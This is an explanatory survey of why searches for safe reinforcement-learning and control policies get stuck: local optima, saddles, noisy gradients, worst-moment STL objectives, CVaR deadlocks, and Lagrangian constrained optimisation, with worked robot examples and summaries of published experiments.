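# Local optima and landscape difficulty in the search for safe policies

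## What is a policy landscape, and how does a search get stuck on it?

In reinforcement learning and control engineering, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a thermostat. Most policies have parameters, which are numbers that must be set before the rule can determine an action. Policy search finds values for them by repeatedly running the policy, scoring the run and adjusting the numbers. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with the other main family of methods, which first estimates how valuable each situation is and then derives actions from the estimates. Where an agent can do harm, the search has to find a policy that is safe and also performs well. It can fail by stopping at a policy that no small adjustment improves, even though a better or safer one exists elsewhere.

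### From a policy to a landscape

A pendulum balanced upright on a motorised hinge is about the simplest case. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, simulated one with a policy that has a single parameter, θ. At every time step, the motor applies a torque equal to θ times the pendulum's angle from upright. The penalty for each step is the squared angle plus w times the squared torque, where w is a fixed weight. Adding up the penalties over 200 steps and averaging over ten runs from different starting angles gives one number for each value of θ.

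Reward is cost with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to make it large. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in one run, or the average of that total over many runs. Many methods also discount later rewards, so that they count for less. A policy's landscape is the return plotted as a height above every possible setting of the policy's parameters. With one parameter the landscape is a curve, and with two it is a hilly surface. Nobody can draw the landscape of a neural network with millions of parameters, but height, slope and distance still have exact meanings there.

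The pendulum's landscape has its true optimum near θ = −0.1, where the motor pushes against the lean just hard enough to overcome gravity. It also has a false optimum near θ = 0, where the motor does almost nothing, the pendulum hangs straight down, and the effort penalty is close to zero. Hämäläinen and colleagues liken this to a simulated humanoid that rests on the ground, which designers can easily cause by penalizing effort too heavily. The larger the weight w, the smaller the difference in quality between the two optima relative to the surrounding landscape.

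*RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (2026) lists several specialised settings in which theorists have analysed landscapes of this sort. In other settings, researchers mostly have to probe the landscape empirically.

### How a search climbs

Hill climbing needs nothing except the ability to run a policy and score it.

1. Pick starting values for the parameters and measure the return.
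2. Change one parameter slightly, up or down, and measure again.
3. Keep the change if the return rose. Otherwise undo it.
4. Go on to the next parameter, and stop when no change of that size helps.

A policy gradient method moves all the parameters at once, in the direction in which the return rises fastest. To estimate that direction from sampled runs, the policy has to be partly random: it assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each situation s. The oldest version, REINFORCE, then applies the update

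θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σᵢ R(i) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here N is the number of sampled runs, R(i) is the return of run i, α is the step size, and the inner sum covers the actions taken during run i. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of action aₜ fastest. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the update as making actions that led to high returns more likely and actions that led to low returns less likely.

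Evolution strategies (ES) put the randomness into the parameters instead of the actions. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, make n copies of the policy, add Gaussian noise σεᵢ to the parameters of copy i, run each copy for a full episode to get its return Fᵢ, and update by

θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ

The method weights each perturbation by how well its copy of the policy performed. It therefore climbs a blurred landscape, in which the height at any point is the average of the original heights in a cloud of width σ around it. The blur removes kinks and jumps, so the method works even where the original has no usable slope. Policy gradients also smooth the problem, through the noise in the actions. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues took under ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk, using 1,440 parallel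 workers. Qiu, Gan and colleagues later used the same principle to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025).

### Where it stops

A policy is a local optimum if no small change to its parameters improves it, though a distant policy may be better. On a plateau, small changes leave the return the same, so the search has no direction to follow.

A saddle point has zero slope, as a summit does, but the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the function −(1 − θ₁θ₂)², which has a saddle point at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, where its height is −1. From there, the height increases if both parameters are raised together and decreases if one is raised and the other lowered. Changing only one parameter leaves the height the same,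 so the hill climber above, which changes one parameter at a time, stays on the saddle even though there is higher ground diagonally next to it.

A cliff is a place where a small change in the policy's parameters makes the return drop sharply. For example, a robot that clears a wall by a centimetre has a policy at the edge of a cliff. A cliff doesn't necessarily stop a search, but the best policy is often right next to one.

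Ahmed and colleagues also give a test for telling these places apart. It measures how the return changes after a short step from the current parameters in a random direction and after an equal step the opposite way, and repeats this for many directions. If both steps lower the return every time, the point is a local optimum. If neither changes it, the ground is flat. If one step raises the return by about as much as the other lowers it, the search is on an ordinary slope. Mixed results suggest a saddle. These conclusions are only probable because nobody can try every direction. Ahmed and colleagues worked with hundreds of parameters, and they warn that the test is likely to miss directions when there are many more.

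Whether a policy is locally optimal depends on the size of the changes considered. A policy can be locally optimal for steps of 0.01 but not for steps of 0.1, because the longer step clears the dip that stopped the shorter one. It also depends on how the designer represents behaviour as numbers, since this determines which policies are neighbours. Hämäläinen and colleagues compared two ways to represent a sequence of pendulum actions, as raw torques and as target angles that a simple controller converts into torques. With torques, early errors accumulate, and long sequences produce a stretched landscape that is hard to search. Target angles distorted the landscape much less, and the same search algorithm reached the optimum considerably faster.

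Salimans and colleagues found a starker case with Atari games. For some games, random changes to a standard network's parameters tended to produce policies that took the same action whatever was on the screen, and ES cannot learn unless some copies score better than others. A different way of normalising the signals inside the network made the policies more responsive to the image, and ES then matched policy gradient methods on most games, with the games and their scoring unchanged. Redundancy also creates flat ground. Ahmed and colleagues point out that many parameter settings can describe the same policy, so moving among those settings does not change the score.

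### Traps and noise

In practice, a search estimates the height of the landscape from a limited number of runs, and the result of each run depends partly on chance. A hill climber that overestimates its starting policy by chance will then reject real improvements, and will look exactly as if it had reached a local optimum.

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found that the landscape around a simulated humanoid's policy looked jagged when they estimated returns from few runs and fairly smooth when they used many. Standard programs of the time computed each gradient from about 2,000 pairs of situation and action. When they compared such estimates with a reference gradient computed from ten million pairs, the match was poor, sometimes with zero or even negative correlation. The agents still improved, so bad estimates do not necessarily halt a search.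 But if a search does stall under these conditions, it may still be on a slope that its gradient estimates are too poor to reveal.

The problem tends to get worse towards the end of training. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) divides the variance of the gradient estimate by the squared length of the true gradient, and computes this ratio exactly for systems with linear or polynomial dynamics. The ratio typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum, and in some regimes it grows without bound. This happens partly because the true gradient shrinks near an optimum, and partly because the policy becomes less random as it improves, which increases the variance of the REINFORCE estimate. Slow or erratic progress is therefore not enough to show that a search has reached an optimum.

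Some traps are real, however. Ahmed and colleagues removed the noise by computing the exact gradient in a simple five-by-five grid world, with a smaller reward in one corner and a larger one in another. The search still ended at a suboptimal policy from about 25% of random starting parameters. That policy lay in a very flat region, separated from the better policy by a sharp valley of poor ones. Using more runs per estimate helps with an apparent trap, but it would not have helped these searches, because their gradients were already exact. Escaping a real trap takes a restart or some other method, as covered in "Which search methods escape local optima, and at what cost?".

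### What the height measures

The shape of the landscape also depends on what the objective measures. Total reward is a sum over every moment of a run, so an improvement at any moment raises it, if only slightly.

A transient objective, such as the furthest a lift overshoots its floor or the closest a car comes to a pedestrian, depends on a brief part of the run, so changes to the rest of the run don't affect it. Buffet and colleagues note that scoring whole runs allows criteria that scoring step by step does not. Their example, the final distance to a target, depends on a single moment.

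A safety constraint divides policies into permitted and forbidden ones. The permitted policies form the safe set, and the constraint does not rank them. Buffet and colleagues observe that in some hazardous domains a good policy must never enter an error state, which a good average over runs does not guarantee. Designers still often build the constraint into the reward by subtracting a penalty for each violation, and they must then decide how large the penalty should be.

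### A robot with two parameters

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with an obstacle on the direct path. Its policy has two parameters, a speed v and a detour d, both between 0 and 1. The return is 10v − 4d, so it rises with speed and falls with a larger detour. If d is below 0.6, the robot hits the obstacle and the return drops by Cv, because a faster collision does more damage.

There is no penalty when d is at least 0.6, and the robot's best policy in that range is full speed (v = 1) with the smallest detour that clears the obstacle (d = 0.6). Its return is 10 − 2.4 = 7.6. The table gives the returns of this policy and some others under a heavy and a light penalty.

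| Policy | v | d | Return, C = 20 | Return, C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, no detour | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| At rest, slight detour | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Full speed, no detour | 1 | 0 | −10 | 5 |
| Full speed, slight detour | 1 | 0.1 | −10.4 | 4.6 |
| Full speed, detour just too short | 1 | 0.59 | −12.36 | 2.64 |
| Full speed, sufficient detour | 1 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

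With C = 20, a hill climber that starts at rest (v = 0, d = 0) and takes steps of 0.1 stays there. The return at rest is 0. Raising the speed v to 0.1 lowers it to −1, and raising the detour d to 0.1 lowers it to −0.4, so the search undoes both changes. The return is −10v − 4d everywhere below d = 0.6, and neither parameter can go below 0. Every small move from rest therefore lowers the return, including moves that combine speed and detour, so rest is a local optimum.

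When C = 5 and d is below 0.6, the return is 5v − 4d. Each of the ten steps in speed now gains 0.5, while every attempted detour loses 0.4. The search ends at v = 1, d = 0, with a return of 5 and a collision in every run. This is also a local optimum, because lowering the speed by a small amount a and lengthening the detour by a small amount b reduces the return to 5 − 5a − 4b. The policy that is both fast and safe is the same under both penalties, but the search ends with a useless robot under the heavy penalty and a dangerous one under the light penalty.

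The reason lies in the slopes. Below d = 0.6, the return changes by 10 − C per unit of speed and by −4 per unit of detour. C appears in the first number and is absent from the second. An all-or-nothing penalty teaches this search to slow down only if C is above 10, and no value of C teaches it to go round. At C = 10 the slope in speed is zero, and the policies with no detour form a plateau along which every speed returns 0. Above that value the search stops at rest and below it the search drives into the obstacle. (If C is under 2.4, colliding at full speed returns more than 7.6 and is the best policy overall. The fault is then in the objective, and a perfect search would find the same collision.)

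C also doesn't change how much return a search must lose to escape either trap. From rest, the search has to lengthen the detour to 0.6 before more speed raises the return, and the return falls to −2.4 on the way. From the collision, it has to lengthen the detour by the same amount at full speed, and the return falls from 5 to almost 2.6. Either way, the detour lowers the return by 2.4. A search can escape the collision in one step by changing d by 0.6 or more. It can't escape from rest by changing only one parameter, however large the change, because the robot must take the detour and pick up speed in the same step.

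Blurring helps only near the cliff. With C = 5, v held at 1, and ES adding noise of width 0.1 to the detour, the blurred return rises towards the safe side from any detour above about 0.42, because enough of the perturbed copies clear the obstacle. It peaks near d = 0.78, some distance to the safe side of the cliff. From a detour of zero, almost no copies get past the obstacle, and the search returns to the collision. A penalty that shrank gradually as the detour grew could provide the missing slope, though graded penalties have their own difficulties ("When does reward shaping help, and when does it create new traps?").

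## Why are objectives set by one bad moment hard to climb?

Before a search can use a transient objective, such as a limit on how far a lift overshoots, engineers have to express it as a number. They often do this with signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time.

### Scoring a run by its worst moment

A plain check of an STL requirement answers yes or no, which is of little use to a hill climber because most small changes leave the answer the same. The robustness value replaces the answer with a margin. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the usual rules:

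- "f is above 0" scores the value of f at that instant.
- "Always f above 0" scores the minimum of f over the run.
- "Eventually f above 0" scores the maximum.
- "A and B" scores the smaller of the two scores, and "A or B" the larger.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.

A run with a positive score satisfies the requirement, and a run with a negative score violates it. If a car has to stay below 120 km/h for 30 seconds, a run that peaks at 90 scores 30, and a run that peaks at 118 scores 2 because it comes close to a violation. A designer looks for a safe policy by trying to raise the score, while a tester looks for inputs that push it below zero. The tester's search is called falsification ("What does it show when a search for failures finds none?" covers its tools and benchmarks).

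The difficulty comes from the minimum. Write f(t, θ) for the margin at time t when the policy has parameters θ. The score of an "always" requirement is then

ρ(θ) = minₜ f(t, θ)

and its slope is the slope of f at the critical instant, the moment when the margin is smallest. All other instants drop out. A robot that passes a wall at distances of 6, 5, 1, 7 and 6 metres scores 1. If a change of policy turns these into 9, 8, 1, 9 and 9 metres, the score is still 1, although the sum of the distances has gone from 25 to 36. (The sum would be a poor safety objective, since wide margins at some moments could make up for a collision at another.) The critical instant may even be the start of the run. A robot that starts 1 metre from the wall can't score more than 1 whatever its policy does, and once it reaches that score the search is on a plateau.

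The critical instant can also jump from one moment to another as the parameters change, and each jump puts a kink in the landscape. Suppose a drone flies past a wall and later past a mast, and its score is the smaller of the two clearances. Its policy has two steering parameters, a and b, and its clearance is 2a − b metres at the wall and 2b − a metres at the mast. With a = b = 1, both clearances are 1 metre. Raising a to 1.1 gives 1.2 metres at the wall but 0.9 at the mast, so the score falls to 0.9. Raising b to 1.1 instead reduces the clearance at the wall to 0.9, and lowering either parameter also lowers the score. A hill climber that changes one parameter at a time therefore stops at a = b = 1, as it does at a saddle point, although raising both to 1.1 would give 1.1 metres at both obstacles.

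This policy sits on a crease, like a roof ridge that slopes upward. A step to either side leads down, and the way up runs along the ridge. A gradient method gets further than the hill climber, but it zigzags and so makes slow progress. It follows the slope of whichever clearance is smaller at the time, and for every five centimetres it gains at one obstacle, it loses four at the other. Smooth replacements for the minimum let several instants contribute at once ("When does reward shaping help, and when does it create new traps?").

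Whether the minimum creates false summits as well as creases depends on whether the search is maximising or minimising it. If the margin at every instant is a concave function of the parameters (a single hill that never curves upwards), their minimum is concave too, and a designer who maximises it won't meet a false summit. The maximum has no such guarantee. A requirement that a robot eventually reach a charger can have one peak for policies that nearly reach it early and another for policies that reach it late. A tester trying to break an "always" requirement has a similar problem when minimising, because each instant can contribute a valley and the search may settle in one that never gets below zero. Real controllers seldom have concave margins, so designers can't rely on the guarantee either.

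### Two limits in different units

The score for an "and" requirement is the smaller of its parts' scores, even when those scores measure different things. Suppose a tester wants to break the requirement "speed below 120 km/h and engine below 4750 rpm", and in one run the car reaches 100 km/h and 4450 rpm. The margins are 20 km/h and 300 rpm, so the score is 20 and the search works on the car's speed. But the engine is closer to its limit in relative terms, with a margin of 6% compared with 17% for the car's speed. Engine speed could rise to 4730 rpm without changing the score.

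Now suppose this car can't go faster than 115 km/h. The search lowers the score to 5 and stalls there, even if full throttle in a low gear would have broken the engine limit.

Changing the units can change which margin the search works on. With engine speed in thousands of revolutions per minute, the engine's margin becomes 0.3 and the search works on the engine instead. With revolutions per hour, the margin becomes 18,000 and has almost no effect on the search. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. Dividing each margin by its limit would turn the search towards the engine in this example, but the percentage left is a poor guide to how hard the margin is to close, which depends on the car. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any fixed formula for combining the scores can avoid the problem, and they note that sums and products don't solve it.

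Their remedy is to keep the scores separate. A tester can break an "and" requirement by breaking either half, so the algorithm treats the halves like two slot machines with unknown payouts (a multi-armed bandit). In each round it picks one half and tries to lower only that score. It then computes a "hill-climbing gain", the drop from the largest score so far to the latest one, divided by the largest. A speed margin that falls from 20 to 15 has a gain of 25%, and an engine margin that falls from 300 to 150 has a gain of 50%, so the two can be compared even though their units differ. The algorithm spends most of the later rounds on the half with the larger gain and occasionally tries the other.

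Zhang and colleagues compared this with Breach, a standard falsification tool, on a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The requirement, close to the one above, was to keep the speed below a limit and the engine below 4780 rpm. They multiplied the speed signal and its limit by the same factor, which leaves the car and the requirement unchanged. They then counted successes in 30 attempts and averaged the counts over several speed limits.

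| Speed multiplied by | Breach | Bandit, ε-greedy rule | Bandit, UCB1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 27.8 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.4 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.6 | 28.0 |

Breach went from almost always succeeding to almost always failing when the units changed. This suggests that the car breaks the requirement much more easily by speeding than by over-revving, since Breach did well when the speed margin was the smaller number and badly when it was the larger. The bandit does not always beat Breach, as its ε-greedy version succeeded 12.0 times in 30 on a fuel-control benchmark, against 14.4 for Breach.

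"Or" is harder, and it matters more in practice because most industrial requirements have the form "whenever A happens, B must hold", which is the same as "not A, or B". A tester breaks such a requirement only by making both halves fail at the same instant. The bandit scores each half only at the instants when the other half has failed, which works as long as each half is easy to break alone. A designer who wants a safe policy can't use the method for "and", because a safe policy has to satisfy both halves.

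Ranking the scores is another way to avoid comparing unlike quantities. Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo (2020), in *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification*, wanted only realistic failures, such as ones where nobody presses the throttle and brake together. In their ranked score, any breach of such an input constraint outweighs the score for the requirement itself. They compared this with a simpler method that makes the constraint part of the requirement. Neither method was better on every one of the 17 requirements, though ranking seemed better on average.

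### Objectives set by the worst runs

Since a good average can hide a rare disaster, a designer may prefer to judge a policy by its worst runs. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean of the worst share α of returns:

CVaR_α = E[R | R ≤ q_α]

Here q_α is the α-quantile, the return that separates the worst fraction α of runs from the rest. With α = 5% and a batch of 400 runs, the CVaR estimate is the mean return of the worst 20.

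Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the standard policy gradient for this objective, which estimates the direction of improvement as

(1/(αN)) · Σᵢ 1[R(i) ≤ q̂] · (R(i) − q̂) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

This is REINFORCE with two changes. The factor 1[R(i) ≤ q̂] removes runs whose return is above the estimated quantile q̂. Each remaining run is weighted by how far its return falls below q̂, instead of by its whole return.

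Suppose that 8% of runs end in a collision and score −100, that all other runs score 50, and that α is 5%. A typical batch of 400 runs contains 32 collisions, so the worst 20 runs all score −100, and q̂ is −100. Each colliding run then has a weight of −100 − (−100) = 0, and the successful runs don't count because they score above q̂, so the gradient is exactly zero.

The objective itself is flat here, so better estimates wouldn't help. If a policy change cuts collisions from 8% to 6%, the mean return rises from 38 to 41, but CVaR stays at −100. CVaR starts to rise only when collisions fall below 5%, reaching −70 at 4%. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success", because the runs used in the search are all equally bad and the better ones are discarded.

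Their theorem says how reliable the deadlock is. Assume that the worst share β of a policy's runs all score exactly the same, and that β is larger than α. Assume also that each training step draws N fresh runs and that only the gradient above changes the policy. The probability that q̂ rises above the tied score at any time in the next n steps is then at most

n · e^(−2N(β − α)²)

For α = 5%, β = 25% and batches of 400, this is below one in ten million over a million steps.

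The restrictive assumption is that scores tie exactly. Ties are common when rewards take only a few values, but earlier convergence proofs for this method excluded them by assuming continuous rewards. If the scores differ slightly, the gradient is very small rather than zero. Many training programs also use momentum, which keeps the policy moving for a while after the gradient vanishes, but in the experiment below the search stayed stuck even with momentum.

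The bound is also weak when β is close to α. With collisions at 8%, the bound exceeds 1 after three steps and so guarantees nothing. A direct binomial calculation shows that slightly under 1% of batches would contain fewer than 20 collisions, and those batches produce a gradient. The search in the example would therefore progress very slowly, while one with ties in 25% of its runs would stop permanently. Larger batches would slow the search further because a smaller share of them would produce a gradient.

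Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the deadlock in a small maze. An agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard deducts a random amount, 32 points on average. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, so the short route still has the best mean return, but the long route has the best CVaR at 5%.

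At first about 70% of training runs took the short route and 10% took the long one. The standard CVaR method learned to avoid the guard, and by about the fifteenth batch up to half of the runs were taking the long route. These successes were never among the worst 5% of runs, so they didn't influence the policy. By the thirtieth batch the agent's behaviour was safe but useless, like that of the robot that stays at rest, and about 90% of runs reached neither the guard nor the target and scored the same −32.

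### Rare failures and wasted runs

Even without ties, an objective set by rare events leaves most of the data unused. At α = 1%, only four runs in a batch of 400 contribute to the gradient. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a designer could sample only from the worst share α of runs, and knew the quantile accurately, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its former value, or a twentieth at α = 5%.

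Plain pass-or-fail scoring is worse still. If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs, about two in three batches of 400 runs contain no failures, and every run in those batches scores the same. Suppose a small change of parameters halves the failure rate to one in 2,000. The designer needs roughly 24,000 runs of each policy before the difference in failure rates is twice its standard error. The landscape does slope here, but with an ordinary budget of runs it will look like a plateau. A robustness value distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass, which helps if near misses resemble the failures that matter.

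### CeSoR

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk), has one part for the deadlock and one for the wasted runs. The first, soft risk, begins training with the ordinary mean return and tightens the objective gradually. At step m of M, it uses the worst share

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) · m/(0.8M))

With α = 5%, the optimiser learns from all runs at the start, so successful runs shape the policy early on. It learns from the worst 41% of runs halfway through training and from the worst 5% during the last fifth.

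The second part changes which runs occur. It assumes that the designer controls some training conditions, such as how often the maze has a guard and how much the guard charges. The cross-entropy method, a general technique for sampling rare events, makes the conditions that accompanied the worst returns more frequent. To correct for this change, each run is weighted by its probability under the original conditions divided by its probability under the new ones. A fifth of the runs still use the original conditions, in case other conditions become dangerous as the policy changes.

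In the maze, the search learned the long route only when it used both the sampler and soft risk. With the sampler alone, it still failed to learn from successful runs. With soft risk alone, it learned the short route past the guard, because the early phase rewards a good average.

CeSoR also did well in two larger simulations. In the first, a car had to follow an erratic leader closely without hitting it, with α at 1%. The leader had a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each of its 20 decisions, so about 4% of ordinary runs included hard braking. CeSoR learned to stay farther back, and its CVaR cost was 28% lower than that of the baselines. The standard CVaR method did worse than a search that ignored risk, even when measured by CVaR. In the second, a program rented servers to handle user requests that occasionally surged. CeSoR kept five servers and added more during surges, while the standard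 CVaR method ran eight all the time.

These results depend on the designer controlling the conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. The schedule for α′ is also a rule of thumb, and Greenberg and colleagues don't claim it is the best one.

### Later methods

Most later work tries to do without that control. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that many tasks call for caution only in some situations. A driver on an empty highway, for example, can simply follow the road. The paper's policy mixes an ordinary return-maximising policy with an adjustable one, and learns how much of each to use in each situation. All runs can train the ordinary part, which also raises some of the worst runs above the tied score. In a maze like Greenberg and colleagues',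 the mixture relied on its adjustable part mainly near the start, where the two routes separate.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR equals the average of all quantiles from 0 to α. They optimise a weighted sum of the usual expression for CVaR and this average, which changes how the gradient is estimated but not the goal. Unlike the usual expression, the quantile average can be learned step by step. A neural network estimates the spread of returns that may follow from each situation, and every step of every run improves the estimate, even when the run is successful. The policy then shifts towards actions that do better than the estimate at the relevant quantile.

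Luo and Delage tested the quantile method with only 20 runs per update. In their maze, with α at 10%, the standard CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping, a 2025 method that ignores any return above a fixed quantile, reached high returns but didn't settle on the safe route from every random start. The quantile method quickly settled on that route from every start. In a lunar lander simulation where landing on the right half of the ground added a random bonus averaging zero, the quantile method was the only one whose landings were almost all on the left by the end. The mixture policy did only slightly better than the standard method in that simulation.

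Luo and Delage left CeSoR out of the comparison because it needs control over the environment, so the experiments don't show whether it is better or worse than their method. Their risk levels of 10% and 20% are also much milder than the 1% and 5% in Greenberg and colleagues' tests, and a method that does well on the worst fifth of runs may still do poorly on the worst hundredth. It is still unknown whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting policy.

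## How do safety constraints trap a search?

Instead of changing the objective so that bad runs count for more, a designer can leave it alone and put a separate limit on harm. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a task in which the next situation depends only on the current situation, the chosen action and chance. The constrained version keeps two totals for each run, a reward and a cost, where the cost might be 1 for every collision. The designer sets a budget b and looks for the policy π that solves

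maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

Here J_r(π) is the policy's average total reward and J_c(π) is its average total cost. Because the limit applies to an average, a budget of 0.01 collisions per run allows a policy that collides in one run out of 100.

### Putting a price on harm

The Lagrangian method turns the budget into a price. It combines reward and cost in one score,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − b)

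where λ, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost and is never negative. The method then alternates between two kinds of update:

1. Search for the policy with the highest score at the current λ. This is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each step earns its reward minus λ times its cost.
2. Measure the policy's cost and set λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c(π) − b)), where η is a step size.

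The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the safety limit and falls while the policy is below it. Many programs save time by making only one small policy update between changes to the weight.

The two-parameter robot shows what can go wrong. Its return was 10v − 4d, for speed v and detour d, and it hit the obstacle if d was below 0.6. If the cost is v in a collision and 0 otherwise, the score is, apart from a constant, the return from that example with λ in place of the penalty weight C.

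Suppose b is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. The hill climber goes to full speed with no detour. Its cost is 1, which is over budget, so λ rises. As with the fixed penalty, no value of λ makes this search go round the obstacle. λ therefore keeps rising until it passes 10 and the robot slows to a standstill. The cost is then 0, which is under budget, so λ starts to fall. As soon as λ drops below 10, the robot returns to full speed.

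Each update raises λ by 0.9η after a collision policy and lowers it by 0.1η after a resting one. In the long run, the search therefore produces nine resting policies for every policy that drives into the obstacle at full speed. The average cost is 0.1, as required, and the average return is 1.

### Why a suitable price exists

The hill climber is at fault in this example, not the use of a penalty weight λ. Let D(λ) be the highest score any policy can reach for a given λ. D(λ) is never lower than the best return within the budget, because a policy within the budget scores at least its own return. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of D(λ) and that best return. If the gap is zero, the highest score at the right λ equals the best return within the budget.

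For the robot, D(λ) is the larger of 10 − λ and 7.6, plus 0.1λ. Its lowest value is 7.84, at λ = 2.4. The best fixed choice of v and d within the budget returns only 7.6, which leaves a gap of 0.24. The gap closes if the policy can choose at random at the start of each run. If it collides at full speed in 10% of runs and takes the detour in the other 90%, its cost is 0.1 and its return is 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 7.6 = 7.84. (Whether anyone wants such a robot is another question, but it is what a budget on average cost permits.)

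Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that random choice closes the gap in general. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action a in each situation s:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The total reward is the sum of r(s, a) · ρ(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ, and the total cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ. The set of achievable frequencies is convex, meaning that for any two policies and any mixing proportion, some policy has the mixed frequencies.

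With finitely many situations and actions, the problem is a linear programme, the maximisation of a linear function under linear limits. It has no local optimum worse than the global one, because any worse policy within the budget can be mixed with the best one in gradually increasing proportion. Every mixture stays within the budget, and the return rises at a constant rate as the best policy's share grows.

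The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). If costs can't be negative, no policy's cost can be below a budget of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover a constraint that forbids every violation.

Neural networks weaken the result only slightly if they are flexible enough. If a network can imitate any policy to within ε, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that multiplies the imitation error by 100. But as Paternain and colleagues point out, many policy networks output only the mean of a distribution, sometimes with its variance, so they can't imitate every policy. Such a network can't choose at random between no detour and a long one without also choosing many detours in between.

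### Traps that remain

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the linear programme is practical only for small tables, because it needs one variable for every pair of situation and action. Larger problems need a network, and the search then adjusts the network's parameters θ instead of the frequencies. Both the return and the cost are curved functions of θ. The straight line of mixtures may pass through policies that the network can't represent. Even where the network can represent them, the gradient may almost vanish if the current policy hardly ever tries the necessary actions.

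Paternain and colleagues deal with this by assuming that, for every value of λ, the policy search gets within some distance δ of the highest score. The error of their final result then includes δ. At λ = 10, the hill climber above can get stuck on a policy that scores 7.6 less than the best one, so δ is at least 7.6 and the guarantee is worthless.

Their own experiment was much easier. An agent in a grid world lost 1 point per step and gained 10 at the goal. The shortest route crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when an exact shortest-path algorithm did the policy search, and shrank more slowly with a single policy gradient step instead. The agent learned to use the safe bridge with both methods. Making the policy coarser, by treating neighbouring squares as one, widened the gap, and with the coarsest version the agent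 learned no successful policy.

Proofs that avoid the assumption have weaker conclusions. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) limit either CVaR or the probability of a high cost, and prove that their multiplier method converges to a locally optimal policy. Yu and colleagues use no multiplier. At each step they approximate the return and the cost with simple quadratic functions, solve that easier problem and move part of the way to its solution. They prove convergence to a stationary point, where the slope gives no direction for improvement, and which may be a local optimum.

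*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the zero gap that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, except for the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. That holds for a search that can find the best policy for any reward, but the difficulty of a local search depends on which reward the multiplier produces. At λ = 0, the robot's landscape is a slope with one summit, at full speed and no detour. Any λ above 0 adds a cliff at d = 0.6 with a second summit beside it, so in this case the constraint creates the trap.

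### A robot among moving obstacles

A reward with a fixed collision penalty is the Lagrangian score with a fixed multiplier. In *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, Andersson and Doherty (2019) tested how well a popular method of the time could optimise such a reward. Their simple simulated robot had no inertia and set its own velocity ten times a second, up to 2 metres per second. It had to stay near the centre of a 3-metre square while up to three round obstacles, each a metre wide, moved randomly at up to half the robot's top speed. The reward was minus the distance from the centre, minus 500 times the depth of any overlap with an obstacle, where a depth of 1 meant complete overlap.

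The robot's neural network was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. With fixed obstacles and similar starting positions, the robot learned quickly. Moving obstacles required at least ten times as much experience. After 40 million steps, or about 46 days of simulated time, the robot still had a hard collision (an overlap of more than 20%) every five to ten minutes. Training for up to 120 million steps with more cautious settings helped only a little. A safe policy probably existed, since networks trained by imitation had already handled harder versions of the task safely.

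Andersson and Doherty then looked for causes in two smaller tests. In the first, an obstacle covered the goal, so the robot had to stop just short of it. PPO learns by trying random actions, but the best policy here has no randomness, because a random move can cause a collision. When the robot's motion was also partly random, training was far slower if the random actions were small. The search may therefore slow down as it approaches the best policy.

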